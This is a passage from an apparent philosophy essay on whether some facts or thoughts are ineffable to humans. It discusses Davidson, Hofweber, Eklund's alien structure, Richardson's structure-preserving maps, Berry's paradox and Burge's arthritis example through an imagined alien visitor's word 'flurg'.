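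This reply does not work if the go-between speaks English. The visitor with the pebbles might have grown up speaking Plutonian, learned English later, and now say that English has no words for most of what she used to discuss at home. Her listeners would clearly understand her English. She could also know a language that she cannot translate, since every child learns a first language without translating it into another. Her listeners might suspect that she is making it up. But if she reads a letter in Plutonian and can then repair a machine that had baffled her an hour before, they have some evidence that she learned something from the letter.

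Davidson's most ambitious argument concerns what a language is. To recognise a language without translating it, we need some other test, and he considers two. The first is whether it organises the world. But a person can organise a wardrobe only because it contains separate things, such as shirts and shoes. To say that the Plutonians organise things differently from us, we would have to know which things they were organising, and that would require translating a good deal of Plutonian.

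The other mark is that the sentences of a language fit the evidence of experience. Davidson argues that sentences which fit all possible evidence are simply true. An alien system of concepts would then be one whose sentences were mostly true but not translatable, and he doubts that we understand what "true" means here. He relies on a condition called Convention T, from the logician Alfred Tarski. It requires a good theory of truth for a language to imply, for each of its sentences, a statement such as:

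"Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.

The German sentence appears in quotation marks, and the words after "if and only if" translate it. If nobody could translate Plutonian into English, nobody could complete such a statement in English for any Plutonian sentence. Davidson concludes that we cannot understand truth in a language apart from translation.

But the convention tests theories of truth, not sentences. If we could not translate Plutonian into English, we could not state a theory of truth for it in English. To conclude that Plutonian sentences could not be true, we must also assume that a sentence can be true only if we could say in our own words what would make it true. Anyone who believes in ineffable facts will reject that assumption.

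### Partial failure of translation

The visitor's word "flurg" is a much smaller problem for an interpreter than Plutonian, because her hearers understand everything else she says. Davidson accepts that one language may have a predicate that matches none in another language. He thinks we can make sense of such gaps when they are small, because we can work out what the speaker is talking about from the parts we can translate. The hearers know which pebbles the visitor is talking about. His argument against total failure of translation therefore gives them no reason to think that English already has an equivalent of "flurg".

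Davidson denies that we can draw a clear line between having different concepts and having different beliefs. The hearers could translate "flurg" as "lucky" and say that the visitor has strange beliefs about luck, or they could leave the word untranslated and say that she has a concept they lack. He holds that no principle or evidence could force them to choose one description over the other.

Evidence can still strongly favor one description over another. Suppose the hearers heat all the pebbles, and the ones that crack are exactly the ones the visitor had called flurg. If "flurg" means "lucky", the match is a remarkable coincidence. A more reasonable conclusion is that she can detect something in the pebbles that they cannot.

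Davidson's method can fail in two ways before the hearers think of heating the pebbles. In the third step, the interpreter looks for a condition that, in her own opinion, holds whenever the speaker accepts a sentence. The hearers have not noticed any such condition, so the method may give them no translation of "flurg" at all, even if the visitor is right every time. It may also give them the wrong translation, because an interpreter who uses only her own concepts is likely to find only those concepts in other people. If "smooth or grey" agrees with the visitor's verdict on 93 pebbles out of 100, the hearers could adopt it and put the other seven verdicts down to carelessness. This simple translation would make her mostly right by their standards, but they would have missed the distinction she was making.

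### Nagel's nine-year-olds and Edward's chess player

In chapter 6 of *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel reads Davidson as holding that everything that exists must be something we could conceive, and accuses him of idealism for it. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward 2009) explains that "we" means people whose mental faculties are roughly like Nagel's. What we could conceive includes what we could learn to conceive, as a person who has never seen snow could learn what it is. According to Nagel, his opponents must assume that if a general concept of ours, such as existence, applies to something, we could acquire the concepts needed to describe all its properties. He replies that we may be like people who never pass a mental age of nine and cannot conceive of many things that we can.

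We can use these nine-year-olds to test Davidson's argument. Suppose one of them tries to interpret what adults say. He can translate sentences about food, weather and football, but he has nothing in his own language that matches "The central bank raised interest rates to slow inflation." He therefore cannot complete the statement that Convention T requires for that sentence. If he concludes that the adults are not saying anything true, he is wrong, and we would be unwise to trust the same reasoning about people who know more than we do.

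The nine-year-old can translate most of what adults say, so his failure is partial, and Davidson accepts small gaps. The example is therefore a counterexample only to the stronger claim that any truth expressible in one language is expressible in every other. Edward attributes this claim to Davidson, but it is hard to reconcile with what Davidson says about unmatched predicates.

Edward objects that Nagel explains why people naturally think that some things are beyond them but does not answer Davidson's reason for disagreeing, which comes from Tarski. He compares this to arguing against determinism merely by explaining why people find it intuitive that they have free will. The criticism of Nagel's chapter is fair, but Nagel's example can help answer the argument from Tarski, as the failed attempt to translate the sentence about the central bank shows.

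Edward's other criticism is that someone may have every concept an explanation uses and still be unable to understand it. He imagines a child who can play chess and sees a player resign. The players tell her that the winner could have forced checkmate in four moves. They explain how in words she knows and demonstrate it on the board, but she cannot follow. Tests show that she can understand simpler cases but will never understand cases like this one. Edward concludes that Davidson could hold that every truth has a translation in our language and also admit that we will never understand some of the translations. Davidson would then not have to claim that we must be able to conceive of everything.

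Whether the child is limited in principle or only in practice depends on what we hold constant. If the losing player has 30 possible replies at each of three turns, there are 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 lines of play. The child could check each one by applying the rules, so with enough time and paper she could confirm that the loser cannot escape. By Hofweber's standard, her limit is therefore practical. Edward holds her mental faculties fixed, and on that assumption she will never see how the mate works as the players do. In either case, he is right that translating a thought does not guarantee understanding it, since an English sentence a million clauses long might translate a visitor's thought perfectly without any English speaker being able to understand it.

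### Missing structures

The nine-year-old lacks concepts such as "inflation", but Hofweber's main worry was that human thought might lack whole structures. Filcheva (2017), in *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations*, argues that this idea is incoherent. She starts from Kant's view that every representation, in thought or language, must have a logical form. A sentence's logical form is the structure it shares with sentences on other subjects. For example, "If it rains, the road gets wet" has the same form as "If Ann is late, Ben gets annoyed." Filcheva concludes that we cannot make sense of a truth whose form we could never represent.

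Filcheva also examines languages that supposedly lack our most familiar structures. "It is raining" reports a feature of the weather without attributing a property to any object, since "it" does not refer to anything. Some philosophers think that a language made up entirely of such sentences could describe a world without objects. Filcheva argues that such a system would not be a genuine language.

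Elementary logic gives some support to the view that humans already have the structures they need to represent the thoughts of a more capable mind. Some connectives join two sentences into one whose truth depends only on whether each of the two is true. There are four cases: both sentences are true, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. A connective must make the combined sentence true or false in each case, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible connectives. English can express all of them using only "and" and "not". For example, "A or B but not both" is equivalent to "not (A and B), and not (not A and not B)". A more capable mind therefore could not have a connective of this kind that we can't express.

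An alien connective would have to depend on more than whether the sentences it joins are true, as "because" does. "The road is wet because it rained" may be false even though the road is wet and it did rain, since a burst pipe may have made the road wet.

The visitor's sentence "The kettle is on flurg the door is open" might contain such a connective. If she can teach her hearers what such sentences follow from and what follows from them, they will learn to reason with "flurg" and so acquire the structure. If they can find no pattern in her inferences, they have little reason to think that "flurg" has a logical role. This dilemma supports Filcheva's conclusion, but it has the same weakness as Davidson's argument. It concerns only what the hearers would have reason to believe, and the visitor's inferences could still follow a pattern that they are unable to learn. Ruling this out requires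 assuming that human minds could use every possible logical form. The Kantian view that every representation has some logical form does not by itself imply this.

Filcheva allows that human thought may not capture everything. She thinks there may be insights into reality that do not consist in representing something as being the case, such as an insight into why anything exists at all. Such an insight would have no content for a sentence to match, so nobody could translate it, but it would not be an ineffable fact either.

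### Hofweber on "everything"

Hofweber doubts that facts exist independently of us, although his arguments for ineffable facts assume it. He thinks this assumption may rest on a mistake about sentences such as "Ann said that snow is white." The usual view, which he calls externalism, is that the words "that snow is white" refer to a proposition, much as "Ann" refers to a person. He favours internalism, the view that these words specify what Ann said without referring to anything.

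An externalist can object that the sentence implies "Ann said something", which seems to require a thing that she said. Hofweber replies that "My daughter wants a unicorn" implies "My daughter wants something", although there are no unicorns. He suggests that words like "something" and "everything" have two uses. In the external use, they are about whatever objects there are. In the internal use, they sum up sentences of the speaker's own language. "Everything exists" is true in the external use, because every object exists, but false in the internal use, because it implies "Santa exists".

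If internalism is correct, "every fact is expressible" uses "every" in the internal way. The claim is then equivalent to an infinitely long sentence that begins "that snow is white is expressible, and that grass is green is expressible" and continues through every sentence of our language. This long sentence is true because each of its parts is true.

Hofweber does not count a missing name as an obstacle, so he begins the infinite sentence with "for any objects", which covers things without names, such as most real numbers. On his account we can represent every fact, so no creature could represent more facts than we can, and the analogy with the honeybee fails.

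This may look like a trick, as if a man claimed to own everything and then explained that by "everything" he means everything he owns. Hofweber answers that the man is leaving out things that exist, whereas on the internalist view there is no collection of facts from which to leave anything out. On this view, an alien inscription that we could not translate even in principle has no content. Hofweber bases his conclusion on what people do when they talk about facts, and notes that Davidson reached a similar one from a theory of meaning. He thinks internalism is true of our language, but considers this a largely empirical question.

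Hofweber calls the resulting view conceptual idealism. It implies that the range of things that could be true depends on us, but not that electrons depend on us or that we decide which sentences are true. Edward's *Has Nagel uncovered a form of idealism?* answers no, on the grounds that holding that everything must be conceivable by us does not make a philosopher an idealist. Whether or not the view is a form of idealism, the question for Hofweber is how much his result rules out.

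The claim that every fact can be expressed seems to rule out less than one might hope, because "every" generalizes only over what the speaker's own language can state. An English speaker who made the claim in 1700 would have been right on that reading, since it covered only the sentences of her own English, which had no word for DNA. Yet we can say that she had no way to state that genes are made of DNA. Nagel's nine-year-olds could also say truly, in their own language, that they can represent every fact. So the truth of the same sentence in our language does not show that we are any better placed than they are.

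Hofweber could reply that the woman in 1700 could in principle have expressed facts about DNA, since somebody could have taught her the word. The same reply would apply to the visitor's hearers, who can borrow "flurg" in a few seconds. But then whether a language can express everything depends on which words and structures its speakers could acquire, which was the original question. Facts about how English speakers use "every" and "that" do not seem enough to answer it.

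### Carrying out another mind's computation

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch calls people "universal explainers" and argues that no other kind of mind could understand something people could not. He accepts that another mind might be faster or have a larger memory, but says people can make up for that with time, paper and computers.

One argument for this view comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing analysed what a clerk does when he calculates by following rules. The clerk looks at a symbol, consults a rule, writes or erases something, and moves on to another symbol. Turing proved that a single machine working in this way could carry out any computation that any other such machine could, if someone gave it a description of the other machine. A person can follow the same rules with a pencil. The argument then runs:

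1. A thinker's thinking is a computation.
2. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation.
3. So a person with enough time and paper can carry out any thinker's thinking.
4. So a person with enough time and paper can think any thought.

If one second of a visitor's thinking took 10¹⁵ steps, a person completing one step per second would need about 32 million years to reproduce it. But this is a practical limit, and the argument concerns limits in principle. The argument's first step is an assumption that many philosophers and scientists accept, though nobody has proved it. The move from the third step to the fourth is much more doubtful.

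Suppose a girl doesn't have the concept "prime". Someone gives her seven pebbles and asks her to arrange them in a rectangle with at least two rows and two columns. She tries every arrangement, fails, and writes "no". She succeeds with nine pebbles and writes "yes". After a few more numbers, she may well notice what the "no" numbers have in common, and she will then be close to understanding what a prime is.

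Suppose instead that she gets a long table of rules for replacing 0s and 1s. When she applies the rules to 111, which is seven in binary, she ends with a 1, and when she applies them to 1001, which is nine, she ends with a 0. The rules give 1 for every prime and 0 for every other number, so she has correctly computed which of the two numbers is prime. But nobody has told her that the symbols stand for numbers, so she cannot conclude that seven sweets will not divide equally among three children, and she does not have the thought that seven is prime. A person can therefore carry out a computation without grasping what it is about.

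The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with his Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Some critics reply that the man does not understand Chinese but the whole system of man, book and paper does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the whole rule book and still not understand Chinese. Even if the critics are right, their reply does not help the argument about human thought, because the thoughts would belong to the system and the man could not use them. If someone passed him a note in Chinese saying that the building was on fire, he would write a suitable answer without learning of the fire.

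Deutsch is interested in people's ability to create explanations, so his view does not have to depend on blind rule-following. A person who had the visitor's computation on paper could study it by changing the inputs, comparing the results and looking for patterns, as the girl did with the pebbles. She could also ask the simulated visitor questions and write out the replies. This would be a much better way to learn what "flurg" means than only following the rules.

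But it might not work. The simulated visitor is a helper like the one in Hofweber's incommunicability test, and she can explain no more in conversation than the real visitor could. The record of her computation adds a great deal of evidence, but a person can have evidence without understanding it, as the child at the chessboard did. Turing's result guarantees that the person can reproduce every step, but she may never find a pattern in the steps that she can understand.

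A defender of universality could suggest that the person's own brain might change to carry out the visitor's computation as part of her own thinking. She would then judge new pebbles herself and combine "flurg" with her other concepts, so she would grasp it by any reasonable standard. If practice with pebbles could produce this change, the thought was already within human reach. If the change required radically rebuilding her mind, then on Edward's reading of Nagel she would no longer count as one of us.

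## Naming and describing thoughts one cannot think

Even if the visitor's hearers can never grasp what "flurg" means, they may still want a word for it so that they can record her verdicts and argue about them. It seems they could get one just by deciding that a word of their own means whatever hers does. If this always worked, they could have a placeholder for any thought, even one they could never grasp.

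### Borrowing a word

Philosophers call this strategy piggybacking. The hearers introduce a new word with a stipulation:

Let F stand for whatever the visitor means by "flurg", if she means anything by it.

People make similar stipulations in everyday life. Richardson's example is using the name "Pete the Robber" for whoever robbed the grocery store yesterday. The police can then ask whether Pete had a car without knowing who he is.

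The stipulation needs a speaker, an utterance and a meaning. If the visitor is a hallucination, F stands for nothing. If she has noticed something about the pebbles but has never used a word for it, the hearers have no word to copy and must use a description instead, such as "the feature that made her put the grey pebble aside". If she is only making noises, "flurg" is meaningless and so is F. She must also use the word consistently. If "flurg" means one thing when she talks about pebbles and another for kettles, the hearers have to say which use they are copying.

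When these conditions hold, the hearers can use F in reasoning to reach truths they haven't been told. Suppose the visitor has a second strange word, "blick", and tells them that nothing is both flurg and blick. If she later calls the grey pebble flurg, they can work out that it is not blick. Their reasoning depends only on the words "nothing", "both" and "not", which they already understood. But if she hands them a new pebble and leaves the room, they can't tell whether it is flurg.

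Another difficulty is that the stipulation produces a name, and "flurg" may not be one. The philosopher Matti Eklund discusses an old version of this problem in *Alien Structure and Themes From Analytic Philosophy*. The German logician Gottlob Frege held that a predicate such as "is a horse" stands for a special kind of entity to which no name can refer. The usual objection is that the phrase "the referent of 'is a horse'" seems to refer to this entity. Eklund notes that the objection extends to other possible languages, since we can use the phrase "the referent of *e*" for an expression *e* of any kind.

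So the hearers can probably refer to what "flurg" stands for, whatever kind of word it is. But a name cannot replace every other kind of word. "The grey pebble, flurgness" is a list, and to turn it into a statement they must add a verb of their own, as in "The grey pebble has flurgness". If "flurg" joins sentences, as in "The kettle is on flurg the door is open", they need an English phrase to connect the name F with the two sentences, and that phrase may not connect them in the way the visitor's word does.

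### Naming a truth and calling it true

The hearers can also name a whole thought, as they did when they called the visitor's thought about the grey pebble T, and then say "T is true". Hofweber points out that any proposition *p* is equivalent to the proposition that *p* is true, because one cannot be true without the other. So anyone who has the word "true" and a name for a truth can state something equivalent to that truth. If stating an equivalent is enough to express a truth, a helper who could name any truth could make any truth expressible, whatever concepts or structures the hearers lacked.

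Suppose an angel writes each truth beyond human understanding on a slip of paper and seals it in its own numbered envelope. A woman who trusts the angel can name the contents of envelope 12 "Twelve" and say "Twelve is true". She is right, but she could say the same of "Thirteen", the contents of envelope 13, and she has no idea how the two truths differ.

One could deny that she has expressed the truth in the envelope by saying that *p* and "*p* is true" have different contents. "Snow is white" is about snow, while "It is true that snow is white" is also about truth. Hofweber is reluctant to divide contents so finely, because mere differences of perspective would then make truths ineffable. He relies instead on his rule that a helper may give us access to any object except "content-like" ones, such as propositions and facts.

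There is a good reason for this restriction. When a helper names a distant star, the hearers still have to supply the rest of the sentence. To say "That star is hotter than the Sun", they use their own concept of heat, and they need a different sentence to state a different truth about the star. When a helper names a proposition, the helper supplies everything that distinguishes one truth from another, and the hearers add "is true" every time. The name also has no parts to show how the truth is structured. Hofweber wants to know whether human thought has the structures needed to represent every fact, so he can't accept a method that would give the answer "yes" for any mind able to use names and the word "true".

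The restriction is hard to state without leaving a loophole, and Hofweber notices one. If *p* is true, then everything has the property of being such that *p* is true. A helper who may not name the proposition could name this property instead, and the hearers could say that the kettle has it. He suggests that helpers might supply only properties that distinguish between objects in the same world, which would exclude a property that everything has. But the property of being the kettle and being such that *p* is true passes this test, because if *p* is true, the kettle has the property and the teapot does not. The hearers could still say that the kettle has this property, which, as long as the kettle exists, is true exactly when *p* is.

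The restriction is therefore reasonable, but it does not mark a sharp natural boundary. Hearers supply most of the sentence when they borrow a name for a star, but almost none of it when they borrow a name for a proposition. A borrowed predicate, as in "The grey pebble is flurg", falls in between. Whether humans can express every truth depends partly on how much of a sentence they must supply themselves.

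### Describing a structure and presenting it

Eklund's book *Alien Structure* (2024) distinguishes describing a structure from presenting it. Suppose "A" is a complete sentence that means the same as "Socrates is wise". Both sentences are true in the same circumstances, but only the longer one shows that the fact consists of an object and a property, which Eklund calls presenting that structure. Someone who says "The sentence 'A' is about an object that has a property" describes the structure without using a sentence about Socrates that presents it.

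In *Varieties of Alienness*, Eklund is interested in structures that no human language can present. The paper calls one language alien relative to another if it has kinds of resources that the other lacks, such as a new category of expression or a new way of combining expressions. For example, a logic with names and predicates is alien relative to one that only has whole sentences. A language is alien without qualification if it is alien relative to all the languages we are familiar with. By this standard, the visitor's predicate for pebbles is not alien, because it is a new word in an old category. Jorge Luis Borges's invented language, described in IAI's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, is not alien either. It is unusual in having a verb "to moon" instead of a noun for the moon, but we already have verbs.

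Alien structure is structure that only an alien language could properly present. English speakers can describe it, for example by saying that angels have terms that refer to something other than objects and properties. They can also borrow one of those terms, intending it to refer to whatever the angels use it to refer to. Eklund replies that even if the borrowed term does refer to the same thing, it does not represent that thing in the way the angels' term does.

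It is hard to give a convincing example of an alien language. In *Three Kinds of Alienness*, Eklund (2024) considers a "flat" language, in which all words belong to a single category, so there is no distinction between names and predicates. Suppose "αβγ" is one of its sentences. If someone who claims that it is alien can explain it in English, perhaps as "α, β and γ stand in a certain relation to each other", it may only look different from an ordinary sentence. If he can explain it only in the flat language, his listener may doubt that it means anything.

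Eklund thinks this dilemma makes it hard to argue for alien languages by example, but does not show that they are impossible. He believes they are possible, because it would be remarkable if human languages happened to contain every kind of resource a language could have. Mahant (2025), in *Alien Structure*, a review of the book, points out that if strange sentences can have familiar contents, familiar sentences might also have alien ones. A community could speak what sounds like perfect English but mean something no English speaker has ever meant, and we would need a theory of how sentences get their contents to find this out.

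The word "present" is also a problem. On one reading, a sentence presents a fact if its parts match the parts of the fact. "Socrates is wise" has two parts and "Socrates instantiates wisdom" has three, so if the fact has two parts, the shorter sentence presents it better. Eklund later raised a difficulty for this reading. If a name refers to an object, a predicate refers to a property and the object has the property, there seems to be a fact whose only parts are that object and that property, so almost every true sentence of this simple kind would match its fact.

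On the other reading, to present a fact is simply to state it truly. Simple sentences of human languages then fail to be true wherever reality has alien structure. Eklund thinks he could accept this result, because only some aspects of reality may be alien, and perhaps no human sentence even tries to describe them. But this reading weakens his reply to piggybacking, because if the hearers' borrowed word can occur in true sentences, he needs another reason to say that they have not presented what the visitor presents.

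### Matching the structure of an alien word

Richardson argues that human words can display alien structure even if we keep the more demanding reading. He uses the mathematical idea of a structure-preserving map, or homomorphism. Suppose that the items in one system combine by an operation ∗ and those in another by an operation ∘. A map *h*, which pairs each item in the first system with an item in the second, preserves structure if, for any items *a* and *b* in the first system,

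*h*(*a* ∗ *b*) = *h*(*a*) ∘ *h*(*b*).

Combining two items and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map to each item and then combining them.

Tally marks are a simple example. We combine two tallies by writing them next to each other, and two numbers by adding them. The map *h* pairs each tally with its number of strokes. If we put a tally of two strokes next to a tally of three, we get five strokes, and *h* gives 5. If we apply *h* first, we get 2 and 3, which also add up to 5. By contrast, a map that paired each tally with the square of its number of strokes would not preserve structure, because 5² is 25 but 2² + 3² is 13.

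Richardson applies the idea to the sentence "A". Suppose the crossbar of the letter stands for Socrates, the upside-down V stands for being wise, and joining them represents Socrates as wise. The map then works as follows:

- *h*(crossbar) = "Socrates"
- *h*(upside-down V) = "is wise"
- *h*(crossbar joined to upside-down V) = "Socrates is wise"

Read this way, the letter "A" displays an object and a property just as well as the English sentence does. So what a sentence displays depends on how people read it as well as on the marks on the page. Richardson then imagines an alien symbol, a circle with a dot in the middle, and introduces the expression "CO" to stand for whatever the symbol refers to. One can stretch the dot into a C and the circle into an O without tearing or gluing anything, so he concludes that "CO" can display whatever the alien symbol displays.

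Richardson knows what "Socrates" and "is wise" contribute to the English sentence, so he knows which parts of the letter to pair with them. But he knows only the shape of the alien symbol. The dot and the circle may not be its meaningful parts, just as the dot on an English "i" has no meaning of its own. The aliens might express one thing by the size of the dot and another by the thickness of the line, and "CO" reproduces neither.

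A map can also satisfy the formula without being useful. Suppose we pair every tally with 0. Two strokes next to three strokes still make a tally, so the left side of the equation is 0, and the right side is 0 + 0, which is also 0. The map satisfies the definition of preserving structure, but it erases every difference between tallies. To display what the aliens display, a map must also keep different meanings distinct, and nobody can check this without a way to tell which differences matter.

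Someone who does not understand a language can still map part of its structure. Suppose the visitor uses the words "kalo", "kami" and "rulo". Her hearers may guess that the first and second halves are separate pieces, predict that "rumi" is also a word, and find that she accepts it. They could then pair each piece with an English syllable and reproduce the way the pieces combine. Similarly, scholars can find recurring groups of signs in Linear A, though they cannot read it. But the hearers have mapped only her words. They don't know what each piece contributes to the meaning, so they cannot display the structure of what she is talking about.

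Richardson accepts much of this. He considers the idea that a sentence's logical form matters, rather than its visible shape, and admits that he cannot construct a map for an alien logical form, because he would have to describe the alien structure in his own terms. He tries to get the same result by stipulating that F has a logical form that preserves whatever matters about the logical form of the alien term. He concedes that this may be impossible in practice but sees nothing that makes it impossible in principle.

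Giving a word a structure seems to take more than giving it something to refer to. A librarian can decide that "Z" will stand for *War and Peace*, but nobody can find the book's third chapter by studying the letter. A defender of the stipulation could compare F to an abbreviation. Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, imagines someone who introduces "S" as an unstructured sentence that expresses what "snow is white" expresses. One possible response is that "S" only looks unstructured and really has the structure of the longer sentence. If so, perhaps F also has the structure of the visitor's term. But people who use "S" can replace it with "snow is white", whereas only the visitor can spell out F.

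Even if the stipulation works, it would not refute Eklund. He allows that people could learn and use an alien language, so he can say that English has acquired an alien element. Richardson's argument is more successful as a diagnosis of the obstacle. Any mark can have any meaning if there are speakers who can use it that way, so the obstacle is probably in the speakers rather than the words.

### Direct and indirect understanding

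Richardson also thinks that humans could speak an alien language but would not directly understand it, because they could not entertain what its sentences mean. The philosopher Ruth Millikan defends a strong version of the direct view, on which people first believe what they hear and only afterwards consider whether to reject it. On that view, someone who hears and understands "The kettle is on" immediately comes to believe that the kettle is on. The visitor's hearers may believe that the sentence "The grey pebble is flurg" is true, but they cannot form the belief it expresses.

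Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is direct in this way or indirect, which requires only knowing that an utterance has a certain meaning. Richardson suggests that both may be genuine kinds of understanding. He expects humans to manage the indirect kind because they could know roughly what an alien language's terms are supposed to refer to without knowing the exact nature of those things. He compares this to how people can understand the word "water" without knowing anything about hydrogen and oxygen.

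But people who know no chemistry can still recognise water, drink it and put out fires with it, whereas the visitor's hearers may know only that "flurg" means whatever she means by it. An English speaker who overhears a Finnish sentence can know that it means whatever Finnish speakers mean by it, without understanding Finnish. If indirect understanding requires more than this, the hearers may not have it. They would need some independent idea of what the visitor is talking about, and how much they could find out would vary from case to case.

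Under Richardson's new definition, a language is alien if direct understanding of the whole language requires cognitive resources that people do not use to understand human languages, or requires using familiar resources in a fundamentally different way. A feature of reality is alien if a mind can represent it only with such unfamiliar resources. So if a connective that we could understand only with these resources joins two ordinary sentences, the combined sentence represents alien structure even though neither ordinary sentence does.

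Humans may be able to understand a language that is alien by this definition. Richardson imagines a language that a person can understand directly only by forming mental images. People can form mental images, but the language is alien if they do not need them to understand ordinary languages. The visitor's hearers might likewise already have the ability they need to understand "flurg" but never have used it for language.

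Ineffable facts are a more extreme case, because no resource of the human mind can represent them. Piggybacking lets people borrow a word for anything, but Richardson argues that this may not eliminate ineffable facts, because language is public in a way that thought may not be. A borrowed word gets its meaning from other speakers and from its causal links to the world, so a hearer can start using the visitor's word at once. It is much less clear that she can get the corresponding mental representation just by deciding to have it.

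### Generalising about a thought and singling it out

The borrowing described so far depends on a visitor who already has the thought. There may also be thoughts that nobody has ever had or will have, but people can still talk about them in general terms. "No thought is both true and false" covers every thought, including those nobody has, and a person can understand it without a list of thoughts. To single out one thought, she needs a name or a description, and something must connect it to that thought rather than another.

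Eklund suggests that God might not need sentences with parts, and could have one simple sentence for every class of ways the world could be. As Eklund notes, someone could object that nothing explains why a simple sentence represents one class rather than another. The objection is not decisive, but it also applies to names for thoughts. "T" names a particular thought because the visitor had that thought when she put the grey pebble aside. A name for a thought that nobody has had needs a different explanation.

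One way to single out a thought that nobody has had is to describe it using thoughts people can already name. "The denial of T" and "the thought that T is true and it is raining" each single out a thought, even if nobody has ever had it. People can continue this way forever, so they can single out infinitely many such thoughts. But they can reach only thoughts that are suitably related to something they can already name or think. Other thoughts may stay out of reach, just as ⅓ is out of reach for someone who has only ½, the integers, and the operations of addition, subtraction and multiplication.

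A relation may also fit two things equally well. The equation *x*² = −1 has two solutions, which mathematicians call *i* and −*i*. Any equation that uses only *x*, real numbers, addition and multiplication is true of both or of neither. For instance, both satisfy *x*³ = −*x*. Mathematicians can say "call one of them *i*" because it makes no difference which one they mean. If two thoughts nobody has had were related in exactly the same way to everything people can name, people could truly say that there were two such thoughts, but "let T be one of them" would not single out either. Similarly, we know in a sense which thief the police mean by "Pete" because only one man robbed the store, but if two indistinguishable men had robbed it, the name would refer to neither.

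If the cardinality argument is sound, no language has enough names and descriptions for every truth, so its speakers can generalise about some thoughts that they cannot single out. As with the real numbers, a helper who speaks another language might still be able to name any one of these thoughts.

### Can there be a thought that no one can represent?

Someone who says "There is a thought that no one can represent" may seem to have represented it. Hofweber grants that objects of which nothing can be truly said raise a real paradox, because we could at least say that about them. Facts that nobody can state do not raise the same problem, because we can talk about a fact without stating it.

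He also discusses a fact that only seems impossible to represent. Suppose nobody ever thinks about a certain pebble. Anyone who thought "Nobody ever thinks about this pebble" would be wrong, so nobody can represent this fact while it remains a fact. But the content is ordinary, and anyone who came across the pebble could think it.

If "represent" only means "cover with a general statement", then people can represent every thought. If it means "single out", one can claim without contradiction that some thought cannot be represented, because the sentence "there is a thought that no one can single out" does not single one out. But there must be either no such thoughts or at least two, because if there were exactly one, the description "the thought that no one can single out" would single it out.

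With whole numbers, even having many examples does not avoid the problem. Bertrand Russell published a paradox that he credited to G. G. Berry, a librarian at Oxford. One version uses this phrase:

the smallest whole number that nobody can name in fewer than fifteen English words

English has a finite number of words, so it has a finite number of phrases with fewer than fifteen words. There are infinitely many whole numbers, so some of them have no name that short, and one of these must be the smallest. But the phrase "the smallest whole number that has no English name with fewer than fifteen words" seems to name that number, and it has only fourteen words.

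A standard solution is to specify which language the names belong to. Let Basic English be English without words such as "name" and "mean", which describe what expressions stand for. The phrase "the smallest whole number that no phrase of Basic English with fewer than fifteen words names" contains the word "names", so it belongs to a richer language than Basic English. There is no contradiction, because a number with no short name in Basic English can still have one in the richer language.

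In 1905, the Hungarian mathematician Julius König used a similar argument about real numbers. By the cardinality argument, some real numbers have no finite description. Unlike a set of whole numbers, the set of these numbers may have no smallest member, just as there is no smallest real number greater than 0, since half of any such number is smaller still. But suppose we could arrange the real numbers in a different order, so that every set of them had a first member. Then "the first real number that has no finite description" would be a finite description of a number that has none.

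König concluded that there is no such order. Most mathematicians now accept that there is one, and they avoid the contradiction by specifying the language of the descriptions, as with Berry's paradox. The usual axioms of set theory also imply that such an order exists without providing a way to specify a particular one. Until someone specifies one, "the first real number" with a certain property does not identify a number.

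Nobody has specified such an order for thoughts, so "the first thought that no one can single out" does not single one out either. Even if someone found an order, the solution to Berry's paradox would still work for a claim about a particular language. The visitor's hearers can say without contradiction that there are thoughts which no phrase in their present language singles out. If she then taught them a word for one of those thoughts, their claim about the old language would still be true.

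The solution does not work for the claim that some thoughts cannot be named or described in any possible language, because the claim would itself have to be stated in one of those languages. It might still be true, provided that there are at least two such thoughts and no describable order puts one of them first. But nobody could show that a particular thought was one of them, because they would have to name or describe it to identify it.

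## Reporting beliefs in borrowed words

The visitor looks at a bridge and says, "The bridge is flurg." The town clerk tells the mayor, "She believes that the bridge is flurg." This report is more ambitious than giving her belief a name such as T, because the clerk is trying to tell the mayor what she believes. The report seems correct, although neither the clerk nor the mayor grasps what she believes.

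### The arthritis patient

People often have beliefs that they only partly understand. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, develops his example of the arthritis patient in three steps:

1. A man has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, for instance that it makes the joints stiff. He comes to think that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. He accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.
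2. Now imagine that the same man, with the same body, the same experiences and the same history of hearing and saying words, lives in a community where "arthritis" also covers various ailments outside the joints.
3. In that community the word does not mean arthritis, so the man there has no beliefs about arthritis. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a different belief, which may well be true.

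Nothing inside the man differs between the two communities. Burge concludes that what people believe depends partly on how others around them use words.

This also helps explain how people can report beliefs they do not grasp. The patient's daughter might know only that arthritis is an illness. If she tells her brother, "Dad thinks he has arthritis in his thigh," her report is true, although she understands the word even less than her father does. She and her father both use it with the meaning it has in their community.

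Burge's argument is controversial. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, thinks it comes nowhere near showing what philosophers have claimed it shows. One complication is that people report beliefs for different purposes. *Two concepts of belief* (1999) distinguishes reports of what people in fact believe, whether or not they know it, from reports of how they think of the matter. The daughter's report is correct if she is reporting what her father in fact believes. If her brother is a doctor and takes her to be reporting how their father thinks of the matter, he may wonder how their father could think a joint disease was in his thigh.

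### Half-understood beliefs and the deferential operator

The daughter could look up "arthritis" in a dictionary, but the clerk can only ask the visitor. He is more like someone who accepts a religious mystery because a priest has told him to. Sperber (1997) argues in *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs* that people use ordinary beliefs freely as premises in their reasoning, but keep a half-understood belief inside another belief that gives a reason to accept it, such as "The priest, whom I trust, says that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one." He writes this as V(R), where R is the half-understood statement and V is the part that gives the reason to accept it. *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing* gives the example of a child who accepts negative numbers on her teacher's authority.

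Sperber thinks it would be risky to remove V and reason with R as if one understood it, because contradictions could arise unnoticed. Removing V may sometimes be impossible. If the believer has no concept for a word in R, Sperber suggests that her mind must put the word in something like quotation marks and use it as a placeholder.

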